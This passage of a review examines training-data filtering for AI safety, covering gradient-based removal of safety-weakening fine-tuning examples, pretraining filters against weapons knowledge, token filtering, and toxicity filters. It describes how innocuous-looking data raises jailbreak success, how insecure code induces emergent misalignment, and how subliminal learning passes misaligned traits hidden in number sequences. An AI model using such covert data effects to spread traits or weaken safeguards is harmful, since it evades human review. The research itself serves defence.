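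In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied attribution to a much larger dataset, Tulu 3. This popular open fine-tuning collection has 939,343 examples and little openly harmful text, but harmless-looking examples can still weaken a model's safety training. The paper cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 such examples, selected by their gradients, raised the success rate of attacks on a model to over 70 percent, compared with 13 percent for 100 random examples.

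They used a small model to compute a gradient for every Tulu 3 example, which took about an hour on eight processors. They then deleted the 20 percent whose gradients best matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers, and called the remainder SafeTulu. For comparison, they separately deleted 20 percent at random and 20 percent using a judge model that rated each example's safety from its content. The table shows the average success rate, over three training runs, of an attack that appends optimised text to a harmful request.

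| Model | All data | Random 20% deleted | Judge's 20% deleted | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu also did best against an attack that builds up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation, but the improvements were smaller, at three to seven percentage points.

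The comparison between gradients and the judge is hard to interpret because the judge gave whole-number scores from 0 to 5 and the researchers broke ties at random. Using the judge's scores removed between 15 and 16 percent of nearly every harmless part of the collection, from maths to tables, which suggests that these deletions were mostly random. If so, the scores singled out only about 5 percent of the examples, and random tie-breaking filled the rest of the quota. When Reddy and colleagues deleted only 10 percent of the data for the smaller Llama model, attacks succeeded 35.0 percent of the time with the judge and 33.7 percent with gradients, a difference well within the margin of error. The advantage of gradients is that they still identified examples worth deleting as the share deleted rose to 20 percent.

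Deleting 40 percent undid the gain, raising the success rate with gradients to 39.0 percent, slightly worse than with no deletion. One likely reason is that the filter also deleted examples that teach safety. Even at 20 percent, it removed about 40 percent of two subsets built to teach safe behaviour, including plain refusals of illegal requests. These examples mention the same subjects as the unsafe answers. Curators could exempt known sources of safety training.

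### When the flagged example looks harmless

Many of the examples filtered out of SafeTulu would puzzle a reviewer. One is a word problem about a girl waiting for a cherry tree to bloom. Another is a conversation in which the user says "hi" and the assistant offers to help. The filter removed maths examples slightly less often than other data, but within one set of word problems it was more likely to delete simple arithmetic stories than problems solved with algebra. In another maths set, it tended to delete solutions in which the assistant's code had failed to run.

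Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they call these patterns only suggestive. They haven't tested whether deleting the arithmetic alone makes a model safer. Some of the arithmetic may have been false positives, and removing it may have done no damage because Tulu 3 contains plenty of similar problems. On a standard test of school maths, three of the four models trained on SafeTulu scored within about 1.5 points of those trained on the full dataset, and the fourth scored higher.

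Human review of each item would not help here. A reviewer would restore the example about Emily's tree at once, and if the gradient score was right, that would bring back some of the harm. Researchers can check such a filter by retraining with and without a whole group of flagged examples and comparing the models, as the random-deletion control did for the full 20 percent.

Attribution flags can also be wrong because their reference examples are wrong. *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) used influence scores to clean the training data for a video-safety detector after a random check found several wrong labels, and kept about 48,000 of roughly 121,000 videos. Its rule deletes any video that makes the detector worse, on average, on a validation set, so mistakes in that set would cause correctly labelled videos to be deleted. People can do more good by checking such a reference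 set than by checking the flags.

Insecure code illustrates another limit of human review, which is that a reviewer may recognize a flaw without foreseeing how training on it will affect a model. Models fine-tuned on code with security flaws sometimes go on to give malicious advice or say that AIs should rule humans, an effect called emergent misalignment. A programmer would notice a line that lets anyone overwrite a file, but would probably not expect training on it to have these effects. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients reveal the connection, using 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 similar secure ones. In a Mistral model that had already become misaligned, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5 percent of the time. In the same model before that fine-tuning, the figure was 43.1 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Gradients could therefore help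 trace the misalignment to the insecure code after fine-tuning, but scoring the examples beforehand would not have prevented it.

In subliminal learning, the data contains no visible fault. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the numbers. The student developed a preference for owls too. Misaligned teachers passed on harmful tendencies in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

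The trait passed reliably only between models that started from the same or very similar weights. The teacher is the original model with slightly altered weights, and the alteration leaves faint statistical traces in everything it writes. Learning to imitate that output shifts the student's weights in the same direction, so the student acquires the trait. Neither a content filter nor a person reading the numbers can detect it, because the numbers have no meaning related to owls. In the cost formulas, such a reviewer misses every harmful item (*e*₁ = 1), so review is not worth paying for at any price.

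If a developer discovers that a model behaves badly, the safest course is to delete everything that model wrote from the fine-tuning data of any model with the same starting weights, however harmless each item looks. This requires a record of which model wrote each example.

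## Experiments that remove dangerous knowledge before pretraining

Language models get most of their scientific knowledge from pretraining, and methods that try to remove it afterwards often only hide it. Some teams have therefore deleted the relevant documents before pretraining. Measuring the effect requires training at least two models from scratch, so these experiments are expensive. O'Brien and colleagues (ICLR 2026) had a $476,000 computing contract and trained each model for about five days on 128 processors.

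### How the list and the classifier work together

O'Brien and colleagues' filter targets text that resembles 24,453 biology papers, which experts had selected as close to weapons research. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of these papers, and a second pass dropped terms unrelated to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that are common in ordinary biology, keeping a term only if the selected papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of the remaining 6,178 terms.

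The list takes very little computing power but ignores context, so a small trained classifier can then score each document the list flags. A classifier trained only on scientific papers might have failed on other kinds of text, so one language model rewrote papers as lectures, articles and exams, and a larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged. Building and running both stages used less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model.

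The list's 98 percent recall and 44 percent precision were measured on a test set that included some of these flagged web documents. On papers and rewritten papers alone, the list's precision was 58 percent.

Llama labeled 8,538 of the 74,865 flagged web documents as on target, which suggests that the list's precision on web text is roughly 11 percent. Llama's instructions were to count borderline cases as on target, so stricter instructions would have produced a lower figure. If these documents are typical, about 31 million of the 34.5 million documents the list flagged in the main corpus were harmless.

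The classifier's threshold determines how many of the flagged documents stay in the training data. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94 percent of the main corpus, or about one in nine of the documents the list had flagged. This agrees with Llama's 11 percent, although the classifier had learned partly from Llama's labels. The data for the last stage of pretraining contains many more scientific papers, and the list flagged 9.36 percent of its documents. The classifier reduced this to about 2 percent with a threshold of 0.5 and 5 percent with a threshold of 0.0105.

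O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105 because they preferred deleting too much to missing something. If the scores were calibrated, the cost formulas would justify this threshold when a missed document does about 94 times as much damage as a wrong deletion, and would justify 0.5 only when the two mistakes are equally bad. They released a model trained on data filtered at 0.5 but left it out of their main tests, so it is unclear whether deleting 0.94 percent of the corpus at that threshold would have worked as well as deleting 8.42 percent at 0.0105.

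### Deleting every flagged document or checking it first

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on what they call proxy knowledge, which is biology close to weapons research but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868. In a second test of 1,076 questions, the model rates each possible answer separately, without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25 percent on both tests.

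The table shows each model's average score on these two tests and its average score on four tests of general ability. All five models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. "List" means every flagged document was deleted, and "list + check" means the classifier selected which flagged documents to delete.

| Main corpus | Last stage | Proxy knowledge | General ability | LAMBADA (one of the four general tests) |
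|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 39.7% | 56.1% | 47.1% |
| List | List | 29.9% | 55.5% | 47.3% |
| List + check | List + check | 30.5% | 57.4% | 51.8% |
| List | List + check | 30.4% | 57.9% | 54.1% |
| List + check | List | 31.0% | 56.2% | 48.9% |

Deleting every flagged document removed about two thirds of the proxy knowledge above chance. Checking the flagged documents first removed slightly less, but the 0.6-point difference means little because, with this many questions, each average has a standard error of about one point. The drop of more than nine points from the unfiltered model is far too large to be random variation.

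The gap in general ability, 57.4 against 55.5 percent, looks more like a benefit of checking. However, about 60 percent of it comes from LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, and LAMBADA scores are unstable. A short round of training on multiple-choice questions raised them by eight to ten points, and in another evaluation in the same paper, the unfiltered model scored 51.9 percent instead of 47.1. With that evaluation's figures, the model's general average would be 57.3 percent, almost the same as with checking.

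Wrong deletions also can't explain the pattern in the table. If they were lowering the scores, the unfiltered model should have scored highest, but it scored below three of the four filtered models. The paper gives results for only one model per setup, so ordinary variation between training runs could account for much of the difference.

The list therefore seems to have been wrong about nearly nine in ten of the web pages it flagged, but removing the flagged pages did not clearly reduce general ability. This fits the earlier estimate that an ordinary web page is worth very little. But none of the four general tests focuses on the material most likely to be lost, such as writing on the economic and social effects of COVID-19. O'Brien and colleagues warn that deleting so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

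The check made the most difference on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The classifier disagreed with a large share of the list's flags there, and most of the deleted posts the researchers looked at were probably harmless. On scientific papers and web pages, the classifier mostly agreed with the list. Auditing a small sample from each source would probably have revealed this difference too.

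Even after successful filtering, the models still answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works better against precise facts, which come from a few documents, than against toxicity, which a model can learn from many kinds of text.

### Replacing or rewriting the deleted text

Deletion also changes the balance of subjects in the remaining data. Most of the documents removed from the last stage were academic papers, so without replacements the filtered model would have seen less science of every kind. It might then have lost useful abilities, and it might have done worse on the proxy test simply because it knew less science. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. They did this for the model whose data was filtered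 with the list in the main corpus and the classifier in the last stage. The replacements tend to be technical documents on neighbouring subjects, so they keep the share of scientific text roughly the same.

Replacing deleted documents with cleared ones gives checking a second use, because a curator who deletes everything on the list has no cleared documents to put back. Replacement also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the model may gain from the added science as well as from having fewer good documents deleted. Training another model with the same number of random replacement documents would have separated the two effects.

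O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with false information, hoping that a model trained on them would learn the wrong facts. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the dangerous content with garbled school biology. They mixed these papers into the last stage for models whose data they had already filtered.

Neither version clearly improved on deletion, and the rewritten papers often raised the proxy scores. One possible reason is that text resembling biology writing helped the models pick up on hints in the test questions. The papers were also rewritten one at a time, so the false claims in one probably didn't match those in another. A model can learn little from a weapons paper full of invented facts, unlike a photograph whose wrong label has been corrected, and these results give no reason to keep such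 a paper.

### A second check that made the filter worse

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents for comparing detectors, so they generated some. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version without the usual refusals produced the harmful ones by answering questions from a weapons-related test.

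Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best detector on these documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the small model scanned everything. Chen and colleagues tried the small model alone, with a list of dangerous names that could add flags, and with Sonnet as a second stage.

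The small model alone worked about as well as any combination. At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, filtering with it lowered accuracy on the weapons-related test from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Guessing scores 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the accuracy above chance. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly, and the results for maths were noisy. The researchers drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so it contained as many examples as the unfiltered one.

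Adding the names brought no consistent improvement, and adding Sonnet made the filter worse. The model trained on data from the two-stage filter scored slightly higher on the weapons-related test than one trained on unfiltered data. Deleting documents about weapons shouldn't increase a model's knowledge of weapons, so the higher score may be noise or may come from the text that replaced those documents. Either way, the second stage eliminated any benefit from the first.

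Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the generated ones, on which Sonnet had performed so well. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in written instructions and that a model learns the boundary better from labelled examples. An answer to an exam question is easy to classify, but a long web page may contain one useful paragraph of dangerous detail, and a checker that judges the page by its general purpose could clear it.

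O'Brien and colleagues used a second-stage classifier trained on tens of thousands of real web documents that the first stage had flagged. That may be why their second stage did little harm, though the two experiments differ in many other ways. A curator who wants to add a checker, whether a model or a person, should test it on real documents that the first stage flagged. A small lead on easy examples, such as 0.96 over 0.94, is weak evidence of which checker will do better on hard ones.

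People at Anthropic read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched what the filter was meant to remove, but the post doesn't give the number of documents read or an error rate. Reading flagged documents also could not have revealed the second stage's problem, which was probably in the documents it cleared. An audit of a two-stage filter needs a separate sample of documents that the first stage flagged and the second stage cleared.

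### Filtering parts of a document

A document filter keeps or deletes each document as a whole. If an article on growing vegetables in water mentions food poisoning in one sentence, a filter meant to remove medical text must either keep that sentence or delete the entire article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford compare document filtering with a filter that acts on individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it without damaging the models' knowledge of biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

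They tested two ways to filter a token:

- **Masking** leaves the flagged token in the text, so the model can read it as context for later words, but the model is never trained to predict it.
- **Removal** also replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. The surrounding text becomes less coherent.

Masking gives the model better sentences to learn from than removal does, but the model may still learn something about medicine because the masked words stay in its input. Removal prevents that but leaves gaps in harmless sentences.

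To compare filters across model sizes, Rathi and Radford measure how much computation the filtering wastes on the target subject. If a filtered model trained with computation $C$ reaches a loss (prediction error) of $L$ on medical text, and an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with computation $C_0(L)$, then:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. After token removal, the model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The exact size of the 7,000-fold figure is uncertain. By the usual rule for scaling model and dataset together, the largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest, so the figure probably depends on extending the unfiltered curve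 to models smaller than any in the experiment.

Token filtering and document filtering both became more effective as models grew. In tests on 521-million-parameter models, with 3 to 50 percent of tokens removed, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same loss on medical text. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

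Document filtering also interfered with later refusal training. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, while models trained with token filtering learned to distinguish the two. A developer who plans to teach refusals after pretraining should therefore test whether the filter makes this harder.

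### Wrong labels and deliberate over-deletion

Token filtering needs a label for every token, and no person could provide billions of them. Rathi and Radford obtained labels for a small part of the data from the internal features of an existing language model, then trained a small classifier on them. It disagreed with those labels 11 percent of the time. They tested the effect of further mistakes by flipping a random share *r* of the classifier's decisions. If the classifier's accuracy is *a*, the new error rate is:

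$$\text{error} = 1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

When the filter's accuracy *a* is 0.89, flipping 5 percent of its decisions raises its error rate from 11 to about 15 percent. Even small increases like this made the filter much less effective. Further errors made less difference once the error rate was high, because the filter was already having little effect.

A curator can partly compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold, which raises recall but also deletes more harmless text. Suppose a low threshold removes 99 percent of medical text and 40 percent of everything else. Under the power law from the pruning research, with the exponent of 0.095 cited there for a language model, error would rise by about 55 percent on medicine and about 5 percent on other subjects. The remaining 60 percent of harmless text still covers most subjects, and a larger model can learn more from each example,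 but it would have far fewer examples to learn from in medicine.

The experiments showed this pattern in models of up to 521 million parameters. Stricter filters brought the larger models closer to the goal of knowing little about medicine and a lot about everything else. But they raised the loss on non-medical text at every size, so a developer has to train a larger model to recover the performance lost when a poor classifier removes non-medical text.

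This seems to contradict the finding by Mohri and colleagues that developers with more compute should loosen their quality filters. The results probably differ because of how much text was available. Mohri and colleagues used a fixed collection, so every deletion left less to learn from, while Rathi and Radford increased the amount of text along with the size of the model. Deleting too much therefore does little harm to a model while its developer has fresh text to spare, but does more as the supply runs out.

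Larger models may also become so good at learning from few examples that the handful of dangerous documents every filter misses could teach them the subject. Rathi and Radford saw no sign of this, but their largest model is small by current standards, and they want tests on models larger than 7 billion parameters.

The researchers also found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on labels for individual tokens. When a weaker classifier supplied the labels, token classifiers could correct for its mistakes, but document classifiers could not. This makes human labelling more practical, because experts could label a few thousand whole documents and a classifier could identify which passages matter.

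### Training against deleted text, or confining it

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removes documents from the training data, then trains models to do badly on some of them. The target is again medicine. A classifier ranks documents by medical content, and the filter deletes the highest-ranked ones until it has removed 20 percent of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, the model takes one step in the opposite direction (gradient ascent) on documents from the top 5 percent, which makes it worse at predicting them.

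The table shows how much each method raised the loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with no filtering, in models of about 1 billion parameters. A good method has a high figure for medicine and low figures for the other subjects.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
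| Document filtering with *DETER* | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Each kind of filtering alone raised the loss on biology about a third as much as the loss on medicine. With *DETER*, the increase on biology was about a seventh of the increase on medicine. Each pretrained model comes from a single run, so small differences may not replicate. Fine-tuning can restore deleted knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi found that intervening during pretraining can make it harder to restore.

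A classifier error can affect both steps of this method. Glarou and Jaggi point out that a medical document the classifier misses stays in the ordinary training data and is also absent from the documents the model trains against. A harmless document that scores too high is deleted, and if it reaches the top 5 percent, the model also learns to predict it badly. This added harm makes *b* larger in the cost formulas, so the stricter cut-off for the second step makes sense. A sample audit should start with the top 5 percent, where a mistake does the most damage. This reasoning is untested, because Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the quality of the classifier.

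Gradient routing is an alternative to deleting flagged documents. Training normally lets every document change any part of a model. With gradient routing, flagged documents mainly change one chosen part, which the developer can remove or switch off after training. Rathi and Radford describe it as an attempt to separate abilities inside the model from the start, and say it could in principle work better when labels are imperfect. Once the chosen part has begun to specialise in a subject, it may also store knowledge from documents that the detector missed.

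A wrong flag would then be less final, because the developer could keep the complete model for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and release the version without the dangerous part to everyone else. The public version would still lack any harmless knowledge mistakenly stored in that part. None of the experiments above compares gradient routing directly with deletion, so they can't show how much of that knowledge would be lost.

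### The missing comparison with human review

None of these experiments tested human review of every flagged document. A classifier or a language model did the checking, while people chose the target papers, wrote the instructions and read small samples of what the filters removed.

O'Brien and colleagues' models trained without any of the 34.5 million flagged documents scored about half a point lower on tests of general ability than those trained on unfiltered data, a difference that may be noise. Even a perfect reviewer who restored every harmless document might therefore produce no visible improvement on those tests. Any benefit would have to show up in tests of narrower subjects, such as public health or the history of epidemics.

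A small trial of human review would be feasible. The smallest models that Rathi and Radford trained, with 61 million parameters, need about 1.2 billion tokens, or roughly a million documents of the average length in the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used. If a detector flagged 8 percent of them, people would need to check about 80,000 documents. This would take around 1,300 hours at one minute per document, or about 5,300 hours at the four minutes needed for a careful reading. Models of this size are too limited for a test of dangerous knowledge, but they are large enough to test whether human review removes medical knowledge with less damage to biology knowledge than a classifier does.

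## Toxicity and quality filters: what they delete and what the loss does

Most filters that developers run on web text are unrelated to weapons. A toxicity filter removes insults, slurs, threats and sexual content. A quality filter keeps text that resembles a chosen standard, often Wikipedia or textbooks, and deletes the rest. This can remove nearly all the text; the strictest filter Mohri and colleagues tested kept only 2 percent.

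One page of abuse that a filter misses does little damage by itself, unlike one weapons protocol. The loss of useful text therefore matters more in decisions about toxicity and quality filters.

### What a list of bad words deleted

C4 is a cleaned collection of web pages used to train many language models. Its builders deleted every page containing any word from a list originally meant to keep a search engine's autocomplete suggestions clean. One entry is "sex", so the rule deletes pages on sex discrimination law along with pornographic ones.

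*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31 percent of the pages, were mostly sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics.

Of all the identity terms checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on deleted pages. A reading of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay", which probably took an afternoon, found that 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Some discussed same-sex marriage. With samples this small, the true shares could be between 13 and 35 percent for "lesbian" and between 24 and 50 percent for "gay", but even the lower figures would justify changing the filter's word list.

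The list also removed pages in some dialects at a much higher rate than in others. A model trained on tweets classified each page by the variety of English it most resembled.

| Variety of English | Share of pages deleted |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The dialect model may exaggerate the gap. If it learned from tweets that a reclaimed slur is typical of African American English, it will label pages containing that slur as that dialect, and the list deletes those same pages. African American English was also very rare. It made up 0.07 percent of the finished C4 and, judging by the deletion rates, would have made up only about 0.11 percent without the list. But by the long-tail argument, losing two fifths of a rare kind of text does more harm than losing two fifths of a common one.

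### Seven filters on the same pages

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and groups the methods for reducing harmful text into eight types. One type involves people. In the paper's examples, people suggested websites to include or wrote and labelled prompts, but did not check flagged pages one at a time.

They then ran seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 web pages each. To see whom the deletions affected, they matched names in the text to a database of 10.8 million people with known gender and origin. Their table shows the share of mentions each filter removed. In it, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

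| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity classifier) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
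| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters which reduce harmful text also make groups vulnerable to discrimination less visible. The table supports this for women. Four of the five toxicity filters removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men of the same origin, though the difference was slight for the hate-speech list and clear for the other three. The table doesn't show a consistent disadvantage for post-colonial people, who lost fewer mentions than Westerners to C4's word list.

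The overall shift is also small. C4's list lowered women's share of all mentions from about 21.5 to 21.2 percent. But the filters in this study removed single sentences, whereas C4's builders deleted whole pages, which removes much more text. The method also counts only people well known enough to be in the database, so it provides little evidence about how filters treat writing by or about everyone else.

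The content of the deleted sentences may matter more than their number. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women in the flagged text, but it was not among their five most common occupations overall. A developer may want to remove that text, but a count of deleted names can't distinguish its removal from the loss of an article about a female politician.

Some of the mistakes would be easy to fix. For example, "married to" was among the five most frequent matches for the hate-speech list. Anyone who sorted the flags by triggering term would notice this within minutes, and deleting the entry would correct every page it affected.

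The toxicity classifiers often disagreed. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and Profanity-check flagged 2,155, but Profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that FastText did. A developer who used Profanity-check to confirm FastText's flags would therefore clear nearly two thirds of them without learning which classifier was right.

Quality filters are a poor substitute for toxicity filters. The Wikipedia-based filter removed 15 percent of all sentences but only about 10 percent of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful. The Reddit-based filter removed 45 percent of all sentences and 31 percent of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences therefore made up a larger share of the remaining text, with relative increases of about 6 percent for the Wikipedia-based filter and 26 percent for the Reddit-based one.

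### Pages deleted for their style or their subject

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether quality classifiers respond to a page's content or its style. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, changing only the presentation and keeping the information. Three popular classifiers scored both versions for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5.

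All three classifiers gave the rewritten pages higher average scores. With the usual cut-off of 3, about 5 to 7 percent of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. A filter can therefore keep or delete the same facts depending on their formatting, and someone who wants to plant text in a training set could exploit this. Part of the rise in scores may be deserved, since a tidy rewrite of a cluttered page can be easier to learn from.

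Some of the error comes from the labels. These classifiers learn from scores that a larger language model assigns. When three people scored each of 100 pages using the same instructions as the model, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. Rewriting had changed the classifier's score most on these pages, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. A few hundred human scores could reveal such a bias before a developer applies the classifier to billions of pages.

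Toxicity filters often confuse a page about harm with a harmful page. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, therefore use three labels in place of two:

- **Safe** pages have nothing to do with any of five kinds of harm, such as hate or self-harm.
- **Topical** pages discuss a harm neutrally or helpfully, like a guide to recovering from an eating disorder.
- **Toxic** pages promote the harm or explain how to do it.

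Mendu and colleagues found that toxic pages made up 2.1 to 4.1 percent of the web collections they measured, and topical pages, which discuss harmful subjects without being toxic, made up 3.4 to 10.6 percent. A filter that can't distinguish the two would probably delete more topical pages than toxic ones. They give the example of a medical article on preventing suicide that a filter flags for the word "self-harm", but they don't measure how often this happens.

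On 491 pages labelled by two experts, GPT-4o with detailed instructions identified toxic pages with 87 percent precision and 79 percent recall. Perspective API had 80 percent precision and 51 percent recall. Up to a third of the test pages were toxic, so precision would be lower on the open web, where toxic pages are rarer.

Mendu and colleagues then used GPT-4o's labels to train HarmFormer, a classifier small enough to run on a large corpus. Its precision on hate and violence was only 59 percent. Most of its false positives across all categories were news-style pages that reported a hateful statement or a violent act without endorsing it. GPT-4o made the same mistake when it labelled the training data, so more of its labels would not help. Experts would have to label some of these pages.

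### Retraining without the toxic text

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) reports an early comparison of models trained on differently filtered text, in which word lists did worse than a filter based on a language model. That filter used the model to measure how likely certain offensive sentences were to follow each document, and deleted documents that made them likely.

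| Training data | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Highest toxicity of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.0% | 0.93 |
| Word list | 62.2% | 0.88 |
| Likelihood filter | 67.5% | 0.78 |

The word list damaged the model's general ability more and reduced toxicity less. Strict classifiers can do similar damage. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), LAMBADA accuracy was 48.5 percent when the filter removed text with a toxicity score above 0.2, and 34.9 percent when the threshold was 0.05. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, which often contain the swearing, sex and violence that toxicity filters flag, so other tests might show a smaller loss.

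Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the largest set of experiments, training 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They scored C4 pages for toxicity with Perspective API and for quality with a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and selected websites. They trained each model on a differently filtered version, then fine-tuned it for each test. The table compares each model's average score on question-answering tests with that of a model trained on unfiltered text.

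| Pages removed | Text left | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic, mild filter | 98% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic, medium filter | 86% | −1.2% |
| Most toxic, strict filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest quality, mild filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, strict filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that toxicity filtering may have lowered the scores simply by leaving less text. That can't explain everything, because the scores rose when they removed the least toxic pages or the lowest-quality ones. Training a model after deleting the same amount of text at random would have shown how much of the drop came from having less text.

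A better explanation may be that the toxic pages included a lot of good writing. Pages that Perspective API rated highly toxic were on average two and a half times as long as a typical C4 page. In the Pile, another collection that Longpre and colleagues studied, books had the most toxic language and some of the highest quality scores. Leaving out books made a model's output less toxic but lowered its question-answering score by 2.7 percent.

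Stricter toxicity filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning on examples. Models trained without the least toxic pages recognised toxicity best on every test. A developer building a content moderator should therefore keep toxic text in the training data, even though a developer building a children's tutor would remove it.

Quality filtering made the models' output more toxic. This fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality filters leave a higher concentration of harmful sentences in the data. But removing the highest-quality pages also made the output more toxic, so concentration can't be the whole explanation.

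### Adding toxic text on purpose

If exposure to toxic text helps a model recognise it, that exposure might also make toxicity easier to suppress after pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding posts from 4chan, a forum known for racist and obscene messages, to about 20 billion tokens of C4. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on each mixture, with 4chan making up between 0 and 25 percent of the data. They kept the amount of C4 constant so that every model had the same amount of clean text.

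Their reasoning starts from the way a model stores concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal activations, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure how entangled a concept *i* is by its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here each *v* is a direction of length one. In a tiny model that had to fit 12 concepts into four dimensions, rare concepts were the most entangled, and they became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. If a filter makes toxicity rare, pushing a model away from toxicity will also disturb other concepts that lie in nearly the same direction.

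Steering finds the direction associated with toxic text in selected parts of the model and shifts the activations away from it as the model generates text. The table compares models trained on C4 alone with models whose training text was 10 percent 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model predicts ordinary text worse.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
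|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Weak steering is the most useful comparison because it barely affected the loss in either model. It left the 4chan model less than half as toxic as the C4 model. Preference training also worked better on the 4chan model, but ordinary fine-tuning gained little.

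Steering worked best when toxic text made up ten percent of the training data, and the steered models got worse when there was more. Ten percent is far more than a web collection normally contains, judging by the 2.1 to 4.1 percent that Mendu and colleagues measured. So the result doesn't show that switching off a toxicity filter would have the same benefit, though it does count against the assumption that training on a toxic page makes a model worse.

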